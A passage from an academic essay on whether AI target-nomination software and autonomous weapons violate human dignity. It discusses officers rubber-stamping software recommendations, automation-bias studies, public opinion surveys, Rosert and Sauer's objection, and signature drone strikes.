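The contract's implications are less clear for an officer who approves a name without reading the file. Skerker and colleagues say that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, not whether anyone exercises it. Taken literally, this would clear an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds, since he could have thought about it. But the accountant example suggests a stricter view. An accountant who signs another firm's work without reading it hasn't done the client's accounts, however capable she is. An officer who approves the software's recommendation without reading the file seems to have similarly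 outsourced the targeting, so he must use the capacity, not just have it.

Skerker and colleagues also interpret Nagel differently, as caring less about who attacks than about the reason for the attack. An attacker respects a soldier by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for something like his ethnicity. They think a sophisticated machine could meet this standard. But the standard also explains why the major's afternoon of review matters. Her reason for killing the man is that he commands a mortar team. An officer who knows only the man's score attacks him because he resembles people who have taken up arms, even if he has done so himself.

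### Reasons that the nomination leaves out

In the Strategy Bridge essay, the retired American colonel C. Anthony Pfaff applies respect for persons directly to decision-support systems. He argues that people who act on a system's output still respect those affected, to the extent that they make the decision, although the machine then stands partly between them and the people affected. In his comparison, a human judge can work out what is relevant during the case, whereas the designers of a machine judge must decide this beforehand. He adds in a note that even a system able to detect several relevant factors still considers only reasons to harm someone, not reasons not to.

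The same is true of many nominations. Software that searches for militants collects signs of militancy, so the file it produces contains only the evidence against the man. If he visits the mortar position because his mother lives next door, his phone records will show the visits but not the reason for them. The major has to look for facts that the software was not designed to collect, and she will probably need other sources.

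Pfaff also defends more automated systems, using a principle from the political theorist Arthur Applbaum. If a rule sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages them, those who follow it can count as acting for that person's sake. Pfaff argues that precise targeting puts nobody at greater risk, so using it shows respect even when a machine makes all the decisions. This is plausible for civilians but not for a junior fighter whom human analysts would never have had time to find. Better software makes his death more likely, so Pfaff can't use this principle to show that the army respects him.

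Rosa Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), doubts that an approving officer can supply the missing judgement. Villar distinguishes control, which includes a person's ability to intervene in time, from judgement, which is a person's own assessment of whether an attack is lawful. In Villar's view, a tool that only displays sensor data leaves judgement intact, but one that correlates the data and generates target profiles does not, because the software selects the features itself and gives the operator a target without the context needed to understand it. Villar gives the example of a civilian who takes part in fighting, where an attacker needs to know what the civilian is doing at the time.

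Villar is concerned with legality, but the argument also bears on dignity. An officer can't learn from a profile built from months of phone records that the man stopped fighting last week. But the argument is too strong as a claim about all machine-generated profiles. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer watches the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and nothing further happens. The reviewer could still understand the scene despite the software's output because the video was available.

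Villar's argument is stronger when the profile replaces the underlying data, or when the officer has no other source. But a profile can also influence an officer who has other sources. Someone who already believes that a man is a militant may mistake a drainpipe on his shoulder for a mortar tube. This is why the major asked a colleague who hadn't seen the score. An army could go further and have officers write down their interpretation of the footage before they see the software's output.

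### The freedom to spare someone

Shany and Shereshevsky would not object to the major's strike on grounds of dignity, because they think human control matters for leaving room for choice. They argue that a dignified life includes the belief that nobody has scripted it in advance, and they cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. A soldier facing humans can reasonably believe that things might still turn out differently, even if his only hope is somebody's whim, while a soldier facing an autonomous weapon can't.

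The mortar commander had that hope, since the major could have let him live after confirming who he was. But suppose she reviews files only for mistakes, so she rejects every wrong name and automatically approves every real fighter. The outcome for a real fighter is then as fixed as it would be with a machine, even though a careful human has read his file.

Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons could lead armies to use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, all the time. In a footnote they recognise a similar danger in software that identifies targets, if nothing stops an army from attacking all of them. An officer who approves every lawful target the software nominates would produce that result, even if she has the formal power to refuse. That power therefore seems too little even to prevent what they fear. If the major is to spare anyone as Orwell did, her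 job has to include asking whether to kill a confirmed fighter.

### When the approver is the real decider

One test of whether an officer really decides is whether she could have rejected the name. The software may have a reject button, but that means little if her superiors want 50 strikes by Friday and make her justify every refusal and no approvals. She has to be able to refuse without wrecking her career.

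The evidence she has also matters. If everything on her screen comes from the phone records that the software used, reading more may only teach her why the software nominated the man. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act and must answer for AI-derived recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed" and can't fully audit. That commander may have the authority to refuse but has little to base a refusal on.

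Finally, it matters whether the officer would have caught a wrong nomination, even when the nomination is right. A teacher who gives every essay an A has not graded the excellent one, although it deserved its A. Likewise, the officer has judged the mortar commander only if she would have answered differently had the evidence about him been different.

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem with credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. EU law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, which Pfaff mentions in his comparison with judges. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise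 the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the bank could not explain the score. The ruling concerns data protection, not targeting in war, but the idea transfers easily. An officer who draws strongly on a score may be signing a decision that the software has in effect already made, whereas the major used the score only as a reason to open a file.

### A hundred nominations, ten of them wrong

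Suppose the software nominates 100 people, and 10 of them are not fighters. Four officers each review the whole list. One studies every case and makes no mistakes. Another rejects every tenth name without reading anything, a third approves everyone, and a fourth tosses a coin for each name. On average, these are the results:

| Officer | Agrees with the software | Rejects wrong nominations | Rejects correct nominations | Approves wrong nominations |
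|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies every case | 90% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Rejects every tenth name | 90% | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Approves everyone | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The officer who studies every case and the one who rejects every tenth name agree with the software equally often, but the first approves no wrong names and the second approves nine. So an army can't use a 10% rejection rate to show that its officers are deciding. Critics also can't use a high agreement rate to show that officers aren't deciding, because an officer who reviewed 100 names perfectly and found the software's only mistake would still agree with the software 99% of the time.

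The share of wrong nominations that an officer rejects is a more useful figure, but it has to be compared with the share of correct nominations the same officer rejects. The officer who tosses a coin rejects half of each, so he isn't telling wrong names from correct ones. A careful officer may also reject some correct nominations, because she thinks that a few of the 90 fighters should live. We would have to read her reasons to learn this, because the totals only count her rejections.

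An army rarely learns which nominations were wrong, especially once the people are dead. It could find out more by planting the names of known civilians in an officer's queue and making sure that approving them could not lead to a strike. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Ten planted names would give only a rough estimate of how often an officer catches wrong names. An officer who catches 90% in the long run would catch all ten only about 35% of the time, and one who catches half would catch eight or more about 5% of the time.

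The major can miss a wrong name and still have made the decision herself, just as a judge fooled by a convincing liar has still tried the case. If she approves a strike on an innocent man because he is carrying his brother's phone and looks just like his brother on video, she has made a terrible mistake, but she did consider him. It is different if she misses nearly all the wrong names, because then her review hardly affects who dies.

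### How people respond to machine advice

The major is imaginary, and real officers might defer to software even with an afternoon to spare. The most relevant recent evidence is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025 the researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, to identify an aircraft in a hypothetical military scenario. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets were less prone than the public to rely on the algorithm too much or dismiss it too quickly.

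This is encouraging, but only modestly so. The cadets were identifying aircraft, not deciding whether to kill anyone. Fewer than half of the 529 whom the researchers invited finished the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice, while an officer who receives a nomination sees the software's answer first. (Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza were probably wrong.)

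An older experiment did involve decisions to kill, and its results were much worse. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory with the marking removed. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random, but the volunteers reversed themselves in most cases when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had almost nothing but a fading memory to check the advice against, so their position was nearly the opposite of the major's. The experiment therefore resembles a hurried approval much more than a careful review.

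But people don't always defer to the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky describe a 2022 study by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, in which national security experts were less willing to start military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. Rejecting a machine's answer can also be a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. An officer who rejects names out of general distrust of machines is no more attentive to the people on the list than one who approves them out of general trust.

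Better software could also make review worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software lists 100 names, 10 of them wrong, and an officer catches eight. The software improves and lists only four wrong names per 100, but the officer has come to trust it and catches only two. Two wrong names get through in both cases, so the strikes are no less accurate, but the officer is paying less attention to each person. If dignity depends on that attention, the people on the list are worse off.

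Attention is also limited. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload use up. Software could give the major more time for each person by doing the routine work, or her commanders could use the time saved to send her more names. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting tool, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. If the 20 handle as many targets as the 2,000 did, each person has about a hundred times as many to consider.

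## Rosert and Sauer's case of a lawful target killed by algorithm

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer consider an autonomous weapon that correctly identifies an enemy combatant and kills him without harming any civilians. No human gives him any attention before he is killed, but nothing else goes wrong. They hold that the killing still violates his dignity, because combatants have human dignity just as civilians do.

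Rosert and Sauer both want a ban, and their article is partly advice to other campaigners, who had mostly relied on the rule of distinction. Campaigners had won a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 by describing mines as weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and another against cluster munitions in 2008 by comparing unexploded bomblets to mines. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2011, it mainly asked whether they were "inherently indiscriminate".

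Rosert and Sauer agree that machines can't yet distinguish civilians from soldiers, because whether someone is a civilian depends heavily on context. But they think an argument based on this failing may have an "expiration date". Engineers might one day give a weapon something like a human commander's awareness of the battlefield, whereas a mine never gets better at recognising soldiers. In 2019 they called this advance unlikely but not impossible, and noted that opponents of a ban were already citing the possibility. They also feared that a case based on protecting civilians might lead only to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas.

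If machines learn to tell fighters from civilians, people should stop objecting that they can't. That possibility isn't in itself a flaw in the objection. It is a problem only for someone who thinks the combatant's death would be wrong even then, so Rosert and Sauer need a separate reason for thinking so.

### Three claims about the dead combatant

Rosert and Sauer's definition of an autonomous weapon, like the American one, requires the machine both to select and to engage targets. Their example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and attacks radars. So in their case a machine both chooses the combatant and kills him, and people who share their verdict could be reacting to either the choice or the killing.

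Software that nominates people for officers to approve falls outside this definition. Other researchers also keep the two technologies apart. Wood and colleagues treat target nomination and autonomous weapons as raising distinct challenges. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) compares how each affects the decision to use force, and separately what role each has in carrying it out. To see what Rosert and Sauer's objection implies for a nominated person, we have to look at their reasons. They run three claims together:

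- Humans must make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, "always and in principle".
- Allowing an autonomous weapon to kill someone treats that person as an object.
- The victim becomes "a data point" for automated machinery that has "no conception" of what killing someone means.

The demand that humans decide fits the who-decides reading. It allows the major's strike but rules out one that an officer approves without reading what they are approving. The complaint about allowing a weapon to kill, as worded, fits the who-kills reading. It applies to Heyns's robot but not to either strike, because a human pilot drops the bomb in both. The two claims lead to the same verdict on Rosert and Sauer's own case, but to different verdicts on the unread approval and the robot.

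Rosert and Sauer base their use of "object" on the German constitution, which protects people from being treated as objects or as means to an end. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, also cites the German court's ruling on hijacked aircraft. But that ruling doesn't support their case about a lawful target any more than it supported Heyns's, and it concerned killing by human pilots. They therefore need another account of what makes an enemy soldier an object, such as the data-point argument.

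### What is wrong with being a data point

Sauer later describes the victim as "a mere data point fed to an automated, indifferent killing machine", objecting both to what the process does to the victim and to the machine.

Turning someone into data can't be the whole problem, since armies killed people based on data before they had AI. A gunner who receives map coordinates may know less about his target than a drone's camera records. Adding that the machine has no conception of killing doesn't obviously help the objection, because a rifle has none either. Nobody thinks a rifle demeans the man it kills, presumably because the soldier aiming it knows what killing is. The machine's lack of understanding seems to matter only when the process that leads from data to death includes nobody who understands what killing is.

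If so, the data-point argument is about who decides. The major first knew of the mortar commander through a set of phone records, but she treated them as a reason to find out more, and she knew what she was ordering. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is a harder case. He knows what a bomb does to a man, so the process includes someone with a conception of taking a life. If that were enough, an army could make any autonomous weapon acceptable by having a thoughtful person press the button. The officer's understanding has to be able to change what happens, and it can't if he only checks for a male voice.

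The phrase "no conception" may also stop being true of machines, because it describes something they lack, just as the argument from distinction does. Language models can already write at length about what a death means to a man's family. People will disagree about whether the models understand any of it, and campaigners who rely on the phrase will have to join that argument. Rosert and Sauer wanted to avoid this sort of dispute about technology. The claim that humans must decide "always and in principle" can't become outdated in the same way, but it needs a defence that doesn't depend on what machines can't do. Asaro attempts one with the example of a juror, who owes the defendant her own judgement.

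Sauer also allows an exception that is hard to reconcile with the data-point argument. He imagines a frigate under mass attack by anti-ship missiles and perhaps piloted aircraft. The crew switch on autonomous defensive fire to survive. He thinks inadvertently endangering human life in this way could be acceptable after the fact. Yet the ship's system registers any pilots as radar tracks, and it both selects and kills them.

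Sauer explains that an exception is conceivable only if nobody has weighed lives against each other and then deliberately chosen algorithmic killing. The sailors were trying to stop missiles. The pilots' deaths may still violate their dignity, with self-defence excusing the violation, or there may be no violation. Either way, his verdict depends on what the sailors chose to do, since the machine would treat the pilots the same way if its owners had sent it to hunt them.

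### The moral burden of killing

Rosert and Sauer also answer the objection that victims are equally dead whether a human or a machine killed them. They think the difference matters to the victim, citing Asaro's view that a death without a meaningful human decision is arbitrary, but matters "even more" to the society that does the killing. Modern democracies already feel less of the political and financial burden of their wars. If no soldier has to live with having killed anyone, the society has outsourced the moral burden too, and Rosert and Sauer fear that it will lose touch with humanitarian norms.

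Sauer later put even more weight on this argument in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, an essay on German policy. He concedes that it may make no difference to the people killed whether a human or an algorithm caused their deaths, but he writes that a society that no longer burdens its conscience with killing risks giving up its basic values.

The concession is in tension with the dignity objection, which is a complaint on behalf of the person killed. Sauer still makes that complaint, saying in the same passage that handing killing over to machines degrades people, including combatants, to objects. He could reconcile the two by saying that an act can wrong someone without making any difference that the person could notice, as in Sparrow's example of mutilating a corpse.

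The moral-burden argument gives some support to the who-kills reading. A sniper who shoots a man on orders may think about it for the rest of his life, even though somebody else chose the target. Suppose ten officers spend a year choosing 1,000 enemy fighters to be killed. If soldiers shoot them, several hundred soldiers may carry some of the burden afterwards, but if drones do, perhaps only the ten officers will. Rosert and Sauer mention the burden on "individual combatants' psyches", so they would presumably think something is lost when drones do the killing, even if humans chose every target.

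But the loss falls on the society that uses the drones. The 1,000 fighters have no grounds to complain that too few of their enemies were troubled by killing them. A state could also reasonably want to spare its soldiers that suffering. Sauer would answer that taking a death onto our conscience is the least we can do when we kill a fellow human being. It is plausible to ask this of whoever orders the killing, but less plausible to treat it as a reason to recruit more people to carry it out.

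The argument is also a prediction, and the history of war gives it mixed support. During the twentieth century, armies became able to kill from further away, and many soldiers never saw the people they killed. In the same century, states adopted the Additional Protocols and the landmine treaty. This suggests that a society can make killing easier on its soldiers without abandoning humanitarian norms. It doesn't refute Rosert and Sauer, because humans still chose the targets and fired, and a treaty records a state's promises, which may not reflect how its soldiers feel.

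### Whether an approving officer still bears it

An officer who approves a nomination is legally and morally answerable for it, but Rosert and Sauer also want the death to weigh on someone's conscience.

The decision to kill may weigh less on a person when software has proposed the name. Verfassungsblog reports that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC have warned of "routinization" among officers who use systems like Lavender. *Humanity in War*, a 2024 article on human control of weapons, argues that operators have to rely on a machine's suggestions because they typically have neither the time nor the ability to check them. Someone in that position can easily tell himself that the machine decided. The officer known as B. said something similar when he described how the machine's coldness made the work easier.

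Humans can also spread the burden of killing without software. By tradition, one member of a firing squad may get a blank cartridge, so that each can hope he didn't kill the prisoner. A chain of analysts, officers and pilots can have a similar effect, because the analyst only suggests a name, the officer only approves it, and the pilot only hits the coordinates he receives.

An officer who felt little at the time may still feel it later. The intelligence officer who added about 1,200 people to a tracking system in one day came to see it as a serious decision. He and others then talked to journalists, which is how the public learned of the 20-second approvals. If an autonomous weapon had found and killed the same people, fewer soldiers would have had something to confess. So even a careless approver preserves part of what Rosert and Sauer want to protect, because he can regret what he did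 and tell his society about it, although this doesn't help the man whose name he approved without reading the file.

### Sauer on machines that advise

Sauer's other writings on military AI cover weapons more than software that nominates targets. Sauer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces*, calls autonomy in weapons "considerably more sensitive" than uses such as logistics, command and control, or searching large databases for signs of a coming crisis. The 2021 article sets aside autonomy in the earlier stages of targeting and refers readers elsewhere. It concentrates on selection and engagement, on the ground that most of the effects it discusses come from giving a machine those two functions, and with them the decision to use force.

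Sauer discusses a simulated attack on an enemy ship that the chief of staff of the U.S. Air Force presented at the Dubai Airshow in 2019. A satellite spotted the ship, machines passed the data along, and the only remaining human decision was whether an American destroyer should fire a missile. Sauer worried that automation bias would stop the humans from correcting a machine's error.

He contrasted this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a satellite warning of American nuclear missiles and judged it a false alarm because he didn't fully trust the system and thought the attack looked odd. Sauer uses the story to argue that humans prevent accidents, which is a point about safety. But it also shows that someone can receive a machine's answer first and still make the decision himself.

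The German essay comes closer to addressing the problem of an officer who approves everything. Sauer writes that human control must not be merely simulated. A weapon's design and the way soldiers use it must let a human understand the situation, foresee the weapon's effects and manage them. He is writing about weapons, but by the same standard, an officer who signs a file without reading it would have only simulated control.

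Sauer also wants Germany to give up autonomous weapons that attack only people, using profiles of features such as faces, gait or body heat. This rule would exclude Heyns's robot, even though an officer had already decided that the commander should die. The rule is therefore stricter than Sauer's principle that nobody should delegate decisions over life and death to algorithms. He may have other reasons for it. For example, a machine that can find one person by their face can also find 10,000 people, and a government might not consider each of them as carefully as Heyns's officer considered the commander.

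### Whether dignity moves the public

Rosert and Sauer predicted that putting dignity first would "gain traction", because most people react to autonomous weapons instinctively rather than from knowledge of the law. They noted that even Sharkey, who doubts the argument, thought it had advantages for campaigners. As evidence of public feeling, they cited a 2013 survey in which 55% of Americans opposed the weapons and a 2018 poll in which 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Sauer later added polls published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which opposition across the countries surveyed rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018. The polls are now old, and they asked about autonomous weapons as a whole.

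The survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* is more useful, because it varies lethality and automation separately. Between January and March 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five countries of the European Union (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses are lethal and three are not, and each group runs from decision support to full autonomy. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

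| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
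| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

Respondents in all nine countries rated the autonomous lethal system lowest, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Identifying targets for air strikes, the use most like Lavender's, scored higher in every country, with the gap ranging from 0.32 points in Taiwan to 0.78 in the United Kingdom. Respondents objected little to automation itself, since they rated drones that jam communications nearly as highly as software that recommends evacuation routes.

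Each rating concerns a different task, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with lethality or automation. The ratings therefore don't establish that people accept machines nominating targets as long as humans decide. The question about air strikes doesn't specify whether the targets are people or bridges, or how long anyone spends checking them. The question about the autonomous system describes a defensive weapon that destroys "enemy units", which respondents might picture as tanks or incoming drones. A weapon that hunts people would probably have scored lower.

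The survey also can't separate objections to machines deciding from objections to machines killing. The autonomous system does both, and no question describes a human choosing a person whom a machine then kills on its own. Someone who objects only to machines deciding could therefore give the same answers to all six questions as someone who objects only to machines killing.

### People who object on principle

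The researchers also measured principled opposition by asking how much people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Average agreement across the three statements ranged from 5.08 out of 7 in China to 5.82 in Italy. In every country, people agreed more with the first statement than with the third. In the United States, the averages were 6.05 and 5.15. This is weak evidence that people are bothered most by machines making the decision, though some may have thought that an autonomous weapon can remain under human control.

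British respondents agreed strongly with the statement about decisions, giving it an average of 6.13, but they rated the autonomous system it seems to forbid only just below the middle of the scale. Some of them may make an exception for defence, as Sauer does for the frigate.

Principled opposition was also only weakly associated with ratings of the six uses together. After the researchers adjusted for other attitudes, age, sex and education, respondents who were one standard deviation more opposed gave ratings only 0.02 points lower on average, and the true difference could be zero. The difference was 0.17 points for the autonomous lethal system alone, in an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, and 0.08 for the average of the three lethal uses. The difference for the other two lethal uses, identifying targets and suggesting attacks, therefore averaged only about 0.035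 points. Belief in the benefits of AI was much more strongly associated with ratings, which were 0.74 points higher for each standard deviation of belief, even for the autonomous system.

The country averages may make the public look somewhat more accepting than it is, because they include only people who answered. About 12% of the sample rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". In France, more than a quarter rated none. People with stronger principled opposition were more likely to be in this group. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically for their main models, and the results hardly changed when they left these people out.

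The survey results give Rosert and Sauer's prediction some support. Respondents were most uneasy about the weapons Rosert and Sauer want to ban, and people who object on principle opposed those weapons more than others did. But the same people objected hardly more than anyone else to software that identifies targets, so a campaign against systems like Lavender probably can't rely on the same feeling. It might do better by telling people about approvals that take 20 seconds, which the survey didn't mention. Respondents also didn't read an argument about dignity before answering, so the survey can't show whether such an argument changes minds.

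### What opinion can show about a moral claim

A survey can't settle whether the combatant's dignity was violated. Large crowds once enjoyed public executions, but that didn't make the executions respectful. Even if 90% of people saw nothing wrong with killing by algorithm, Rosert and Sauer could consistently reply that those people were mistaken.

Public opinion matters more to some versions of the objection than to others. Sparrow's argument from convention depends on it, and would weaken if people came to see a robot as just another missile. Opinion may also matter legally, because the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Some campaigners use the clause to argue for new law. Rosert and Sauer think this is worthwhile, but worry that the clause is controversial and would draw campaigners back into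 legal disputes.

Surveys can also show what people are objecting to, even if they don't show who is right. Researchers could describe the same lawful target to everyone and vary only how he is selected and killed. In one version, an officer studies his file, and a drone then finds and kills him on its own. In another, software names him, an officer approves the name without reading his file, and a pilot drops the bomb. People who found only the first death undignified would be objecting to who kills, while those who found only the second undignified would be objecting to who decides.

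## Strikes that people chose from phone and movement data

In a signature strike, humans choose the target and fire, but they don't know who the target is. They attack because someone's behaviour matches a pattern, or signature, that they associate with militants. The CIA began launching such strikes from drones over Pakistan in 2008, under President George W. Bush. President Barack Obama continued them, and in 2012 he allowed them in Yemen as well. The dignity objection shouldn't apply to these strikes if it is about machines, but they look like a clear violation if it is about reducing people to data.

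The CIA has not published its procedure, and most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to journalists. A typical strike seems to have gone roughly like this:

1. An intercepted call, an informant or a passing drone draws attention to a compound, a convoy or a group of men.
2. Drones watch the place, sometimes for days, while analysts build up a "pattern of life": who comes and goes, who carries a weapon, who stands guard.
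3. Analysts compare what they have seen with a set of signatures, such as training with weapons or moving explosives.
4. A senior official approves the strike, and a crew far away fires a missile.

The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama personally approved the riskier strikes in Pakistan, about a third of the total, and left the rest to the CIA. Some State Department officials complained that the signatures were too loose. Men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. In March 2011, missiles killed about 40 people at a meeting in Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan. American officials maintained that the dead were militants. Pakistani officials and survivors said that most had come to settle a dispute over a mine, and such a meeting may look much the same from the air as a meeting of militants.

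American officials at first justified drone killing as a response to confirmed, high-level terrorists. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that standards fell as the killing became routine. They quote Obama's later admission that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

### How far software ranked people

A former drone operator told The Intercept in 2014 that crews sometimes located a wanted man's SIM card and attacked whoever was carrying it, although militants had learned to swap cards or give them to other people. Officials responded that they never relied on a single piece of information. The same year, Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency and the CIA, said, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata means records of who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

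None of this requires software that ranks people, since an analyst can track a phone number from a list, but the National Security Agency's Skynet program did rank them. Leaked slides describe the agency testing Skynet on the records of about 55 million phone users to find people who travelled and made calls as known couriers did. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whose work involved meeting militants. Nobody killed him, which suggests that a high score didn't automatically lead to a strike. The slides don't show whether anyone chose a target by score alone.

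The number of likely errors also makes it less likely that software alone chose the targets. If such a program wrongly flagged only one phone user in 10,000, it would flag 5,500 innocent people out of 55 million, and someone would still have to separate the couriers from the journalists. The public evidence therefore suggests that people decided whom to kill after software helped determine whom analysts looked at. Officers using Lavender's scores reportedly stopped doing most of the work of checking the people it flagged.

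### Watching someone without knowing his name

An attacker can think hard about a man without knowing his name. In January 2015, an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance before the strike had not revealed that the hostages were there. Suppose analysts had spent those hours watching one man hand out rifles, set up a mortar and direct its fire. Without knowing his name, they would know what he was doing and could consider whether to kill him. They would know much more about him than a sentry knows about the soldier he shoots. On the who-decides reading, killing this man would respect his dignity as much as any killing in war does.

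In a strike on a SIM card, the attackers may have the target's name, rank and a thick file on him, but not know who is holding the phone. If they know that people often lend their phones and don't check who has this one, they have made no judgement about the person they are about to kill.

An official can be fairly sure that each man in a group is a fighter and still expect a strike on the group to kill somebody who isn't. Suppose 20 men gather at a camp, and the signature is right about each of them 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are fighters is only about 36%. An officer who shells a trench also decides about a group, but he can tell who is in it from their uniforms.

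The data-point argument ignores these differences. Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source on how special operations staff saw the people they hunted with drones. To an analyst, such a person was "just a 'selector'", meaning an identifier such as a phone number that picks out someone's communications. Staff eventually stopped using the person's name. They had a name and dropped it, so even a careful identification did not prevent what the data-point argument complains about. (Renic and Schwarz add that this happened mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy and strain.)

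### The criticism that the objection condemns too much

Gunners who fire at map coordinates and pilots who bomb a barracks without seeing who is inside also reduce people to data. If that violates dignity, the objection condemns much of modern war and no longer explains what is special about autonomous weapons. Lim (2019) argues more generally that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Opponents have to name a morally relevant difference between humans and machines.

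Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, could find no argument for singling out autonomous weapons, as she wrote in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog that gave her own view and not the organisation's. Opponents of these weapons often borrow from Kant, who based dignity on autonomy. If autonomy means our ability to make our own choices, an autonomous weapon destroys that ability when it kills someone, but so does an air strike or a rifle.

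She then tried an account from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who treats dignity as a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. Being killed by something lower may degrade a person of that rank, which would explain why the nature of the killer matters on the who-kills reading. Pop objects that a virus would then also violate the dignity of the people it kills, which is hard to believe. A defender could answer that the insult comes from whoever sends the lower thing, as when a jailer sets dogs on a prisoner. But a gunner who fires a shell also sends a lower thing, so the defender still has to explain why most weapons are not degrading.

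In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) denies that soldiers treat their enemies as objects, because nobody can kill an object and soldiers attack their enemies as threats. Attackers can't act on whatever else is valuable about a man while he remains a threat, but they must once he surrenders. A machine that obeyed the law of war would treat him the same way. Sparrow wanted attackers to maintain an interpersonal relationship with their targets, and Zając replies that almost every form of modern combat lacks one. In his view, enemies have a right to certain treatment but no right to have their attackers think about them in a certain way, and few soldiers in history have contemplated the value of each life they took.

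This fits a firefight better than a signature strike, where the attackers infer the threat from data and need good grounds for doing so. Zając also argues that a process can't be both arbitrary and reliably lawful. Suppose, though, that 95 of the 100 men in a valley are fighters. An officer who attacks a man for living there will be right 95% of the time, and so will an analyst who watches each man closely and misjudges one in 20. They are equally reliable, but only the analyst has a reason that concerns the man himself, and that would still be true if both were right 99% of the time.

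Zając thinks one dignity argument, the argument from mercy, survives but is too weak to justify a ban. His example is Ulysses S. Grant, the Union general in the American Civil War, who declined to fire his artillery on Confederate troops fleeing across a bridge. Grant's men had to fight the same troops over the following week, so his mercy put his own soldiers at risk. Zając makes an exception for children and others whom armies force to fight, but thinks commanders could protect many of them by changing the machines' orders.

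Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, and that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists. He also points to reconnaissance by fire, an ordinary practice in which soldiers shoot into a place where enemies may be hiding to find out whether anyone is there. Because they choose a patch of ground rather than a person, they know less about whoever they hit than a drone analyst usually does.

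In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a later reply to his critics, Heller (2025) adds that the law of war has its own "machine logic". The law sorts people into pairs of categories, such as combatant and civilian, mostly by what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. If it is degrading to classify people by a few visible features and kill them on that basis, the law of war permits soldiers to degrade each other routinely.

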